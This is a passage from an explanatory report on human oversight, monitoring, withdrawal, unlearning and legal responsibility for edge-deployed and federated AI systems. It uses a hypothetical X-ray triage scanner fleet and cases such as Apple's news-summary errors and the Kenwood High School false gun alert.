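This is the "double black box" that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe. Real systems can combine the scores using a far more complicated rule than addition.

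Putting a reviewer at each institution wouldn't solve this. Suppose the coordinator matched the X-ray to the wrong patient's medical history. The radiologist would correctly find that her hospital's score fits the image, and a family doctor would correctly find that his network's score fits the history, but the prediction would still be wrong.

As a safeguard, the system could show the reviewer both scores and alert her when they point strongly in opposite directions. She could then phone the other institution and check the patient's identity. Showing the score reveals something about the medical history, so the institutions would have to agree on who may see it. For urgent decisions, the hospital could also have a model that uses only the X-ray.

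### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Beck and colleagues measure undercorrection, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts, and overcorrection, the share of correct answers that a reviewer changes. In the X-ray example, undercorrection is 20% and overcorrection is 5%.

How often reviewers overrule the model is a poor substitute for these measures. The reviewers in the example overrule it on 550 of 2,000 images, or 27.5%. Reviewers who overruled the same share at random would correct 165 errors and introduce 385, leaving 820 errors, compared with 600 without review.

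A hospital can estimate both rates by mixing images with known answers into the queue, but it needs a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her true rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. If she catches 16 of 20, the likely range widens to between 58% and 92%.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because Beck and colleagues' participants would have looked excellent on a test made up of swapped digits. Each hospital could use its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses, without sending scans elsewhere, though outside radiologists should help choose the cases, as with the acceptance tests. Tests should also include correct answers, since a reviewer could otherwise pass by overruling everything.

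### Judging a case before seeing the model's answer

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The X-ray system could hide the triage category until the radiologist has entered her own. The hospital could then measure automation bias directly by counting the cases in which a radiologist first judges correctly and then switches to a wrong answer from the system, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes.

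*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object themselves before seeing the AI's answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are encouragingly low, but the comparison doesn't show how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

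Independent judgement is most useful when two people review a case. If two radiologists each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, they will both miss only 4% of them, or 24 of the 600 flagged errors. But they may well miss the same errors if both have already seen the same wrong answer, so their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI assistance raised agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74 on a standardised scale, which could reflect better reading, shared reliance on the AI or both.

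This method takes longer because the radiologist has to read the image without help. Hospitals could reserve it for a random sample and for cases where the model would lower a patient's urgency.

Brief warnings may help reviewers catch AI errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The light was based on the average rating from three other AI models, so it would help less with errors that all the models share. Doctors might also stop checking cases with a green light.

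### Limits on workload

Reviewers who have to check 2,000 flagged images a day will be tempted to speed up, and the research gives no clear figure for a safe workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure and automation bias inconclusive. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, simple comparisons showed almost no link between time spent and accuracy, but people who spent longer were more accurate once the analysis accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

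A hospital could set its own limit on reviewers' workload by comparing how many planted errors they catch in the first and last hour of a shift. It would also need to add staff or flag fewer routine cases to keep unread images from piling up.

Making it easy for reviewers to disagree with the AI costs less than hiring extra staff. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong figures, though they also rejected fewer correct ones. A scanner that requires a written explanation for every override might have a similar effect. In the same study, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

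### Measuring the whole system with READY

A hospital ultimately needs to know how often patients get the right answer from the model and its reviewers together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a framework for testing this before deployment. For a system that either accepts a result or sends it to a person, its basic formula is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Here $R$ is the overall share of correct results, $c$ is the share of cases the system accepts without review, $a$ is the accuracy on those cases, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. In the X-ray example, $c$ is 98%, $a$ is 99.59% and $a_h$ is 90.5%, so $R$ is 99.41%, which matches the 590 errors in 100,000.

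By the same formula, reviewers would have to get 95% of the flagged images right to reach 99.5% accuracy. No review team could reach 99.7%, because that target allows only 300 errors and the system leaves 400 unflagged. To reach it, the hospitals would have to improve the model or flag different images.

Chatrath and colleagues tested the framework on 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose the rule for sending cases to review, and the other half to test it. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify for a 76% target, the first had to send 39.2% of its cases to people and the second only 29.6%, because the second system's stated confidence predicted its errors better.

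No clinicians reviewed those cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, which capped every system's overall accuracy at 90%. If the real rate were 80%, overall accuracy would fall by about four percentage points for the first system and three for the second. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the 90% rate is an assumption, and their framework calculates the lowest success rate at which a system would still qualify.

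The X-ray hospitals should measure $a_h$ on the images that the system actually flags, because these are harder than average. They also need confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of unflagged images, or they won't know how many errors the system fails to flag. As with the acceptance tests, both figures should be available for each hospital separately.

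## Monitoring deployed models and withdrawing faulty ones

The accuracy the hospitals measure before deployment can fall afterwards, even if nobody changes the model. The mix of patients changes, detectors age, and a software update can alter every image. The manufacturer therefore needs people who monitor the scanners in use and can remove a faulty model from them.

### What a monitoring team can observe

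Edge deployment mostly hides the inputs and outcomes, which are the evidence the team needs most. The table shows this for the X-ray scanners.

| Evidence | Example | Where it is | When the team could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The X-ray images | On the scanner | Usually never, except as summaries such as average brightness |
| Outputs | Triage categories and the model's confidence | On the scanner, which can send counts | The same day, if the scanner connects |
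| Device health | Software version, processing time, failed exposures | On the scanner, which can send it | The same day, if the scanner connects |
| Outcomes | Confirmed diagnoses | In hospital records | Days to months later, or never |

Data on device health is the easiest to collect because it need not reveal anything about a patient. In *Apple Intelligence & Privacy* (2026), Apple says it may record the approximate size of a request sent from a phone to its private servers, the feature involved and the time taken, but nothing about the content. Such records would show that a server was slow, but not whether an answer was wrong.

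Outcomes arrive late because other people have to establish them. A doctor, often at a different institution, may need a CT scan or a week of observation to confirm a diagnosis. If confirmation takes 30 days, a fault that makes the model misjudge one scan in 500 will cause 2,400 errors across the fleet before the first confirmed diagnosis arrives.

The outcomes that do arrive are a biased sample. When the scanner marks a patient as urgent, she soon gets further tests, which expose any false alarm. But if it marks a patient with a collapsed lung as non-urgent, she may go home, and the error comes to light only if she gets worse and someone connects her return with the earlier scan. A team that relies on confirmed diagnoses will therefore tend to underestimate missed cases, which are the more dangerous errors.

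### Drift and local faults

Drift after training can change $P(x)$, how common each kind of image $x$ is, or $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y$ is the correct category for that image. For example, a new detector that produces darker images changes $P(x)$, while a new guideline that treats small collapsed lungs as urgent changes $P(y \mid x)$ without changing the images.

A program on the scanner can detect the darker images by comparing their brightness with that of the training images. It cannot detect the new guideline, so a radiologist has to tell the monitoring team about it. A change also does not always mean that the model has got worse. During a flu outbreak, for example, a care home's patients are sicker, so the share of urgent scans should rise.

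Fleet averages can hide a serious fault on a few devices. Suppose the scanners normally mark 10% of X-rays as urgent, and a fault stops ten of the 2,000 from marking any. The fleet's average falls from 10% to 9.95%. With 40,000 X-rays a day, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.15 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop.

Checking each scanner separately works much better, but it takes several days. A healthy scanner that takes 20 X-rays a day will mark none of them as urgent on 12% of days, so after one day the ten faulty scanners look the same as about 240 healthy ones. After five days, the chance that a healthy scanner has marked nothing is only about one in 38,000, so the faulty ones stand out. Detecting a scanner that marks half as many scans as it should would take closer to a month. The team should also compare each scanner with its own past results, because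 patients in ambulances are sicker than those in care homes.

Averages over different kinds of decision can mislead in the same way. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a bank fraud model for which 23% of decisions overall lacked an explanation of the required quality, compared with 62% of the decisions with the highest regulatory risk. This is one researcher's account of a single non-edge system, but a team monitoring scanners could easily be misled by an overall average too.

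### Checking a random sample

Counts won't reveal every fault, so the manufacturer could also send technicians to test some scanners on an object with a known correct reading. If $f$ of $N$ scanners are faulty and the technicians test $m$ at random, the probability of finding at least one faulty scanner is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{f}$$

If ten of 2,000 scanners are faulty and the technicians test a sample of 100, each faulty scanner has a 5% chance of being tested. The probability that the sample misses all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the technicians find at least one only about 40% of the time. Testing 600 raises this to about 97%.

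This assumes that the test always reveals the fault. If it does so only half the time, testing 600 scanners has about an 80% chance of finding the fault.

Testing scanners where a fault seems likely helps more than testing a larger sample. If all ten faulty scanners are among 200 in ambulances, testing 100 of those 200 has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. As in a staged release, the sample should include every setting, with more scanners from places where staff have complained.

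Each scanner could also test itself by running the model every night on 20 stored X-rays and reporting any changed answers. This would take little computation and cover the whole fleet. It would catch a corrupted model file but not a worn detector, because the stored images never pass through the detector.

### SPATIAL and the cost of explanations

A count of urgent scans can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not what the model now relies on. Ottun's thesis presents SPATIAL, a prototype that lets a person inspect this on a dashboard. It has four main components:

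- AI sensors are pieces of software inside an application that request measurements of one property, such as fairness or resistance to attack.
- Micro-services are small, separate programs that compute the measurements. Developers can replace one without rebuilding the others.
- A gateway passes each request to the right micro-service.
- The dashboard shows the results as charts or text, and lets the operator compare two versions of a model side by side.

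Some of the micro-services use SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Ottun tried SHAP on a phone application that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for help. As he corrupted more of the training labels, the explanations for similar falls became less alike, which could serve as a warning. In a second test, an attack on a model that classifies network traffic cut its accuracy from 96% to 71%, and SHAP showed that the importance of one feature had almost doubled. Ottun notes that such a change is not enough to identify the cause.

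He also measured how long the system took to respond, with up to 100 simulated users at once.

| Request | Average response time |
|---|---|
| SHAP explanation | 0.23 seconds |
| LIME explanation | 0.24 seconds |
| Numerical measures, such as fairness scores | About 1.6 seconds |
| Charts of those measures | About 16.9 seconds |
| Simulated poisoning attack, including retraining | About 18 seconds |

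Explanations for images were slower. Ottun had to reduce the load to between 5 and 25 simultaneous requests, and even then LIME took more than a second, with delays that grew steadily as users were added. He concludes that explanation methods need dedicated machines, which makes the system more expensive and harder to maintain.

For the X-ray fleet, the main obstacle is probably reviewers' time rather than computing power. The scanners take 40,000 X-rays a day, or about one every two seconds, and a hospital group could buy enough machines to explain each one. But spending ten seconds looking at each explanation would take 111 hours of staff time a day. It makes more sense to compute explanations for a random sample and for scanners whose counts look odd.

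Access to the data is a harder problem because many of SPATIAL's measurements need the model and the data together, but the images stay on the scanners. Each hospital could run the micro-services on its own server and send out only the results. It is still unknown whether people would then catch more faults, because Ottun's load tests and attack experiments measured the system rather than operators using it.

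### Private telemetry

Telemetry is information that devices send back about how they are used. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how Apple learns what people use its AI features for without reading what they write. Only devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics take part.

For short texts, such as the descriptions its software turns into custom emoji, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular phrase. To provide differential privacy, the devices sometimes send a random answer instead of the true one. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

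This doesn't work for whole emails, so Apple starts from synthetic ones. A language model writes many messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, again with noise, which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which messages the devices choose most often, but not what any one device chose. It can then write variations on the popular ones, such as an invitation to play soccer, and repeat the process. The resulting messages resemble real email closely enough for testing a summariser.

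This is a clever way to learn what people typically write about, but it is poorly suited to finding rare faults. Suppose the manufacturer polled its 2,000 scanners about a fault that affects ten of them, and each scanner answered truthfully half the time and by coin toss otherwise. If no scanner were faulty, about 500 would answer yes. With ten faulty scanners, the expected number is 505, but the actual count typically varies by about 19 through chance alone.

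The manufacturer shouldn't need to add privacy-protecting noise to most of its monitoring data, because a scanner's software version and error codes don't describe patients. It can collect these from each scanner without noise and protect only the data derived from images. Even a daily count of urgent scans could reveal something about a patient if a scanner in a small care home was used on only one person that day, so weekly counts would be safer there.

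Apple's method also measures topics rather than mistakes. It can show that people receive many invitations, but not that a summary changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday". Somebody has to read both the original and the summary to find that error.

### When outsiders find the error

In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about a false news alert on iPhones. Apple's software had summarised notifications from the BBC's app and told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

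The phones computed these summaries themselves. Apple (2024) describes an on-device model with about three billion parameters, to which engineers added adapters, small components each trained for one task, such as summarising emails, messages or notifications. (Apple has since moved to its third generation of models, which includes two for devices.) Because the summaries were on the phones, engineers would have had no central record in which to look for false headlines.

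Apple had tested the summariser before release on 750 carefully chosen responses for each use, and knew that summaries sometimes lost important nuance. But a test of this size can't rule out rare errors. Even if all 750 responses had no errors, the true error rate could have been as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 errors a day at a hypothetical volume of one million news summaries a day.

The BBC had a strong reason to complain because the false alert appeared under its name. A wrong summary of a private message might only confuse two friends, who would have no reason to report it. A company that relies on complaints will therefore learn about errors that embarrass an organisation before it learns about errors that harm people who never find out what went wrong. The X-ray manufacturer would have the same problem with missed cases.

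Apple did not reply to the BBC until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. After further criticism, it disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported the change on 16 January, at least two weeks after the complaint. The phones kept producing summaries for other apps but showed them in italics.

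Switching off one category was sensible because it stopped the most damaging errors without removing the whole feature. But the change came in a test version of the next operating system, so phones on older software presumably kept summarising the news until their owners updated them or turned the feature off.

Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep its AI news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, which no summariser can guarantee. Apple brought them back in the later test versions of its '26 operating systems with a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. The warning is accurate, but it leaves readers to check for errors, which they can do only by opening the article. A button for reporting wrong summaries, and for sending Apple the original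 text with the user's permission, would help Apple more than the warning does.

### From detection to confirmation

To withdraw a model, someone has to detect the fault, decide what to do, send the order to the devices and confirm that they have carried it out.

If each scanner connects on 80% of days, independently of the others and of its own past, the number of scanners still running the faulty version after $t$ days is on average

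$$2{,}000 \times 0.2^{t}$$

That leaves 400 after one day, 80 after two and 16 after three.

In this case, a slow decision to withdraw the model does more harm than slow distribution of the order. The fault that misjudges one scan in 500 causes 80 errors for each day the manufacturer takes to decide. After it sends the withdrawal order, the scanners that have yet to connect cause only about 20 more errors in total. A company can save days by agreeing in advance what evidence will trigger a withdrawal.

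Real connections are less regular, though. Suppose 100 of the scanners are in remote places and connect on only 10% of days, while the others connect often enough to keep the overall average at 80%. After three days, about 81 scanners, rather than 16, still run the faulty version. After a week, 48 still do, almost all of them remote. The manufacturer has to telephone those sites and may have to send someone with the update on a memory stick.

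A scanner that has downloaded the new version may still be running the old one until somebody restarts it. The confirmation should therefore contain a fingerprint of the model the scanner is running. If a scanner has sent no confirmation, the team should assume it is still using the faulty model.

Engineers could also make each model expire when its scanner has gone seven days without a connection. This would stop faulty models on lost or forgotten scanners, but in any given week it would also switch off the model on nearly half of the 100 remote scanners, even when nothing was wrong. A prominent on-screen warning seems better than an automatic stop.

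### Restoring, restricting or disabling

Once the manufacturer has decided to act, it has three main options.

| Action | What happens on the scanner | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The model stops giving results for one group, such as children | The fault may affect other groups too |
| Roll back | The scanner returns to the previous version | The old version may not suit current conditions |
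| Disable | The scanner takes X-rays but gives no triage category | Urgent patients wait in the ordinary queue |

Rolling back is usually the best choice if the fault came with the latest version. Each scanner should store the previous version so that rolling back requires only a short command instead of a large download. But drift can make the old version unsafe. If a new detector has made every image darker, the previous model may read those images just as badly, so engineers should test it on recent images before restoring it.

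Disabling the model can do more harm than the fault, even though it seems cautious. Suppose that without the model, staff would misjudge the urgency of one more scan in every 100. That would add 400 errors a day across the fleet, compared with 80 from the fault. Disabling the model is right when it is worse than having none, or when nobody knows how bad the fault is.

The power to disable a fleet remotely is also dangerous. Someone who stole the manufacturer's credentials could switch off all 2,000 scanners at once, or force them back to an old version with a known security flaw. An employee could do the same by mistake. The scanners should accept such an order only if two authorised people have signed it, and the order should never be able to stop the X-ray function itself. Getting a second signature takes some time, so somebody has to be available to sign at night.

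### Mixed versions and local models

During a staged release or a withdrawal, several versions of a model run at the same time. The version used in an ambulance might classify a patient as urgent and the version used at the hospital might classify her as non-urgent, although her condition hasn't changed. Every result should include the version number of the model that produced it, so that staff can see why the two results differ. The monitoring team can also use these numbers to compare error rates by version, since an average over all versions could hide a faulty one.

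Local adaptation makes faulty models harder to detect and replace. Suppose each of 20 hospitals trains its copy of the model further on its own patients. Testing the shared version then doesn't show how any of the 20 adapted models behaves. If the manufacturer replaces them all, every hospital loses its adaptation. If the hospitals then adapt the corrected model to their own labels, the hospital that labels a kind of partly collapsed lung as non-urgent will reintroduce the same mistake.

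If a scanner kept its local changes in a separate adapter, it could drop a faulty adapter and keep the shared model. Apple's adapters typically take up tens of megabytes, and a phone can load or replace one without altering the underlying model. Replacing the shared model and keeping the adapter is riskier, because an adapter trained for one shared model may not work with its successor. Each hospital would have to repeat its acceptance test on the combination it uses.

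### Removing one hospital's influence

Sometimes the model works well but one client's data should no longer be in it. A hospital may leave the federation, or a patient may withdraw consent. Federated unlearning tries to remove the influence of such data from the trained model. Subtracting the hospital's own updates isn't enough, because its influence has also spread through the other hospitals' updates.

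The exact solution is to retrain without the data. Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, use the retrained model as the standard for judging all other methods:

$$M^{*} = \mathrm{FA}(D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ is the part to forget, and FA is a complete run of federated averaging. An approximate method starts from the existing model, $\mathrm{FA}(D)$, and is designed to approximate $M^{*}$ with less work. According to *Forgetting to Witness* (2026), such methods reduce the data's influence to an acceptable level instead of removing it completely.

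One approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters so that the model does worse on the data it is meant to forget. Another, FedEraser, replays the training history with corrected versions of the updates that the server has saved. FedEraser needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) finds that existing retraining strategies involve either every client or some clients besides the one that wants to leave. In cross-device training, many of the original phones may no longer be available to take part. The paper also criticises most methods for relying on artificial divisions of data.

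Approximation does not always save much time, however. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) stores only selected checkpoints from training and reports that its method is two to three times faster than retraining. If the 20 hospitals could retrain in a day, they would save at most 16 hours and would then have to worry about what the method had failed to remove. Retraining is probably the better choice for a small federation with a moderately sized model, although Chen and Shu call it prohibitive across many hospitals.

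### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Chen and Shu compared 12 approximate methods with retraining on medical images. They found that accuracy is often useless as a test of forgetting, because a model that has learned from other hospitals still does well on the departed hospital's patients. The table gives some of their results for outlining polyps in endoscopy images. The first two columns of figures show how well the model's outlines overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The last shows how well a membership attack could tell whether particular images were in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

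| Method | Overlap on the forgotten client's images | Overlap on the other clients' images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.570 | 0.640 | – |
| Retraining | 0.557 | 0.647 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.551 | 0.648 | 0.769 |
| Gradient ascent with limited steps | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.493 |
| FedEraser | 0.597 | 0.670 | 0.505 |

The membership attack shows that gradient ascent left clear traces of the images the model was meant to forget, even though its overlap scores were almost identical to those of retraining. Limiting the steps removed the traces but made the model worse for everyone. FedEraser did best here, although its attack score rose to 0.645 on another collection of polyp images.

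Gradient ascent can also ruin a model. When Chen and Shu used it to remove a client from a blood cell classifier, accuracy on the remaining clients' data fell to 7.3%, compared with 60.4% after retraining. The clients in both tests were simulated by splitting public datasets, so real hospitals might get different results.

A hospital that leaves the federation has to trust that the server ran the unlearning method. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether the server followed the procedure correctly from whether the data's influence is gone. Evidence that the server followed the procedure does not establish that the influence is gone, or the reverse.

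Cryptographic proofs address the first question. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), for example, departing devices use hashes, a kind of fingerprint, to check that the server hasn't forged the result. Such a proof would be valid even if the procedure left traces, as gradient ascent did. Proofs also become slow and large for big models. Trusted hardware is faster, but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, its signed report shows that the right program was loaded, not that it finished without interference.

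Tests on the finished model address the second question. A client can use membership attacks or markers. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes VeriFi, which lets a departing participant embed markers and later check whether the model still responds to them. PrivEraserVerify has a similar test, which the removal passes if the marked data's measured influence is below a set limit.

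Markers are easy to check, but the hospital has to plan for its departure while it is still training. A server that recognised the marked images could also remove only those images' influence from the model. Deliberately training a medical model to respond to odd images also puts patients at risk, so the federation would have to agree on harmless markers.

For the 20 hospitals, the most convincing arrangement would be to retrain the model, have an outside auditor confirm which hospitals took part, and let the departing hospital run a membership attack on the retrained model. If the departing hospital's labels were the problem, though, correcting them would be better than removing all its scans.

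The scanners will also keep running the old model until they install the clean one from the server. EU data protection law gives organisations one month to act on a valid erasure request, and they can extend this deadline by two months in complex cases. If the 100 remote scanners each connect on only 10% of days, about four will still be running the old model after 30 days.

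## Who is responsible when oversight is shared

Withdrawing a faulty model prevents further harm, but someone still has to answer for the harm it has already done. Suppose a scanner in an ambulance marks a patient with a partly collapsed lung as non-urgent, and she waits too long for treatment. One hospital's labels taught the model this mistake, a committee approved the release, the manufacturer installed the model and a radiographer accepted its answer. Three questions apply to each of them:

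- Could they have prevented the harm?
- Did they have a duty to prevent it?
- Can anyone prove that they failed?

All four could have prevented it, but their duties differ. The radiographer was caring for the patient, while the hospital that supplied the labels had no contact with her and may owe her nothing beyond what its contract with the federation requires. The radiographer had the least influence over the model, yet their failure is the easiest to prove. The scanner's log shows that they accepted the category at 3:42 am, but if the federation used secure aggregation, the server has no record of what that hospital's update did to the model.

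### What each party can see and change

The table lists the parties in the X-ray system. A deployer is an organisation, such as an ambulance service, that uses the scanners in its work.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The code and the test scores | The network, the training method and the thresholds |
| Server operator | The hospitals' updates, or only their sum | Who takes part, how the server combines updates and when training stops |
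| Hospital that supplies data | Its own images and labels | Its labels, and whether it takes part |
| Scanner manufacturer | Device health, counts and complaints | The release, the screen, the fallback and the withdrawal |
| Deployer | Local incidents and staffing | Whether and where to use the scanner, and who oversees it |
| Remote radiologist | The image and the model's answer | One patient's category |
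| Radiographer on site | The patient and the model's answer | One patient's category, and whether to call for help |

Nobody in the table can see both the wrong labels and the patient they harmed. One organisation may also have several roles. If the largest hospital runs the server and employs the remote radiologists, it would have to investigate complaints about labels its own staff made. The federation's contract should therefore name an outside investigator.

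### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties for high-risk systems to providers and deployers. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) loosely describes providers as making AI systems and deployers as using them. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

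That exception matters for edge devices because someone who uses an AI app on her own phone for private purposes is not a deployer, unlike an ambulance service. In such private use, there is no professional user who must train an overseer or keep logs, so almost all the oversight duties fall to the provider.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

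Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if the system may be dangerous.

For the scanner, this means the manufacturer must provide a way to override the model, and the ambulance service must give its radiographers the training and authority to use it. But a radiographer can't learn about a limitation that the manufacturer never found, so both organisations could do everything reasonable within their own roles and still leave the patient without effective oversight. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that EU law falls short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The problem is worse if the people who need to share information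 work for different organisations.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. With a scanner, it may be unclear who controls the logs. If the device stores them locally and overwrites them when its memory is full, the manufacturer and the hospital might each assume that the other has copies. They should settle this in the purchase contract.

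These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The later date would normally apply to a medical device like the scanner. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the manufacturer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

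### When a federation has no obvious provider

Under EU data protection law, organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers and must agree on who does what. The AI Act has no equivalent category of joint provider, so a federation has to work out which of its members is the provider.

If the manufacturer sells the scanner and the model under its own name, it is the provider. If the hospitals set up a company that releases the model, that company is the provider. If each hospital instead puts the model into service under its own name, there could be 20 providers, each also a deployer. A hospital that only supplies updates for someone else's product is probably neither a provider nor a deployer of that product, even if its labels caused the fault.

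Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* that clients and servers naturally share legal responsibility, and they describe ways to shift more of it to the server's operator. This would give regulators and patients one organisation to approach. But the operator can't see the data, and with secure aggregation it can't see the individual updates either, so it would take on a duty it couldn't fulfil.

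The difficulty is clearest with data quality. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to use training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. According to the EDPS's *Federated Learning* (2025), nobody in a federation can compare one source's data with another's or check the training data as a whole, and it may be difficult to judge whether a source is credible. The paper also states that decentralisation does not exempt providers from data protection law.

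The EDPS suggests several indirect checks. For example, the server can add one client's parameters to the global model and test whether its predictions improve. This could reveal harmful labels, but only if the test data are correctly labelled and the server can see that client's contribution separately.

The federation could fill part of the gap by contract. Each hospital would document its labelling guidelines, report changes to them and let an outside radiologist check a sample of its labels. If a hospital broke these rules, the provider could point to the breach. Without a contract, the provider might be held responsible for labels it had no right to inspect.

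The EDPS also says federated learning improves accountability, because an organisation that keeps its data can better control who uses them and for what. This is true of access to the data. A hospital should find it easier to show that nobody copied its X-rays, but that doesn't explain why the model misjudged a patient.

### Becoming a provider by changing the model

A hospital that adapts the model to its own patients may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

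A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Three invented changes to the X-ray model show the difference:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The scanner retrains its adapter every month, within limits that the manufacturer tested and documented | The manufacturer remains the provider |
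| A hospital's engineers retrain the whole model on local scans, which the manufacturer didn't plan for, and accuracy falls for some patients | The hospital probably becomes the provider of its version |
| A hospital starts using a model for adults on children | The hospital probably becomes the provider because the purpose has changed |

When a deployer takes over in this way, the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. Still, a small hospital might become responsible for a conformity assessment, technical documentation and long-term monitoring after a few days of fine-tuning. A manufacturer that wants hospitals to adapt its model should therefore define the permitted changes in advance, much as it would in an FDA change control plan.

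The meaning of "affects compliance" can still be disputed, since a hospital may not know whether local training has made the model worse for a small group. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, which federations need more than most. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 is useful for organising oversight but explicitly does not determine where the law requires oversight.

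### The Kenwood High School alert

Responsibility can quickly become unclear even without federated learning. On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn detained four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from school cameras for guns, had flagged a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos. School safety staff had cancelled the alert before the police set out.

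People had reviewed the image more than once. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Omnilert's monitoring staff verified the image and forwarded it to the school district. The table follows the district's timeline, as The Banner published it. The time of dispatch comes from a later lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
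| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's safety staff and a state school-safety official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | Officers arrive at the school |

The district's timeline and the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education both put the cancellation before the police response, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* can be read as putting it after the search.

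The inspector general found that the principal had missed the cancellation. The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

The students give a different account in their lawsuit, filed in November 2026. They claim that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

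Many people could have prevented the incident. Omnilert's staff could have rejected the image, the principal could have phoned the security office, and the school's police officer could have asked whether anyone had confirmed the alert. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police, and Omnilert says all fifteen also received the cancellation. A designer could have prevented the confusion by making the original link open a page marked "cancelled".

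The division of duties was less clear. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) makes the district's safety department responsible for validating or cancelling alerts and for notifying the police if it validates one. But the district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified later that week that principals are expected to work directly with the security office. If the district gave two accounts of the rule within days, the principal may not have known it either.

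Investigators heard that the district had trained principals in person before activating Omnilert, but they couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. As a result, nobody could show that the principal had been told what to do. Logging inside the AI system would not have supplied the missing records, because they concerned a staff meeting.

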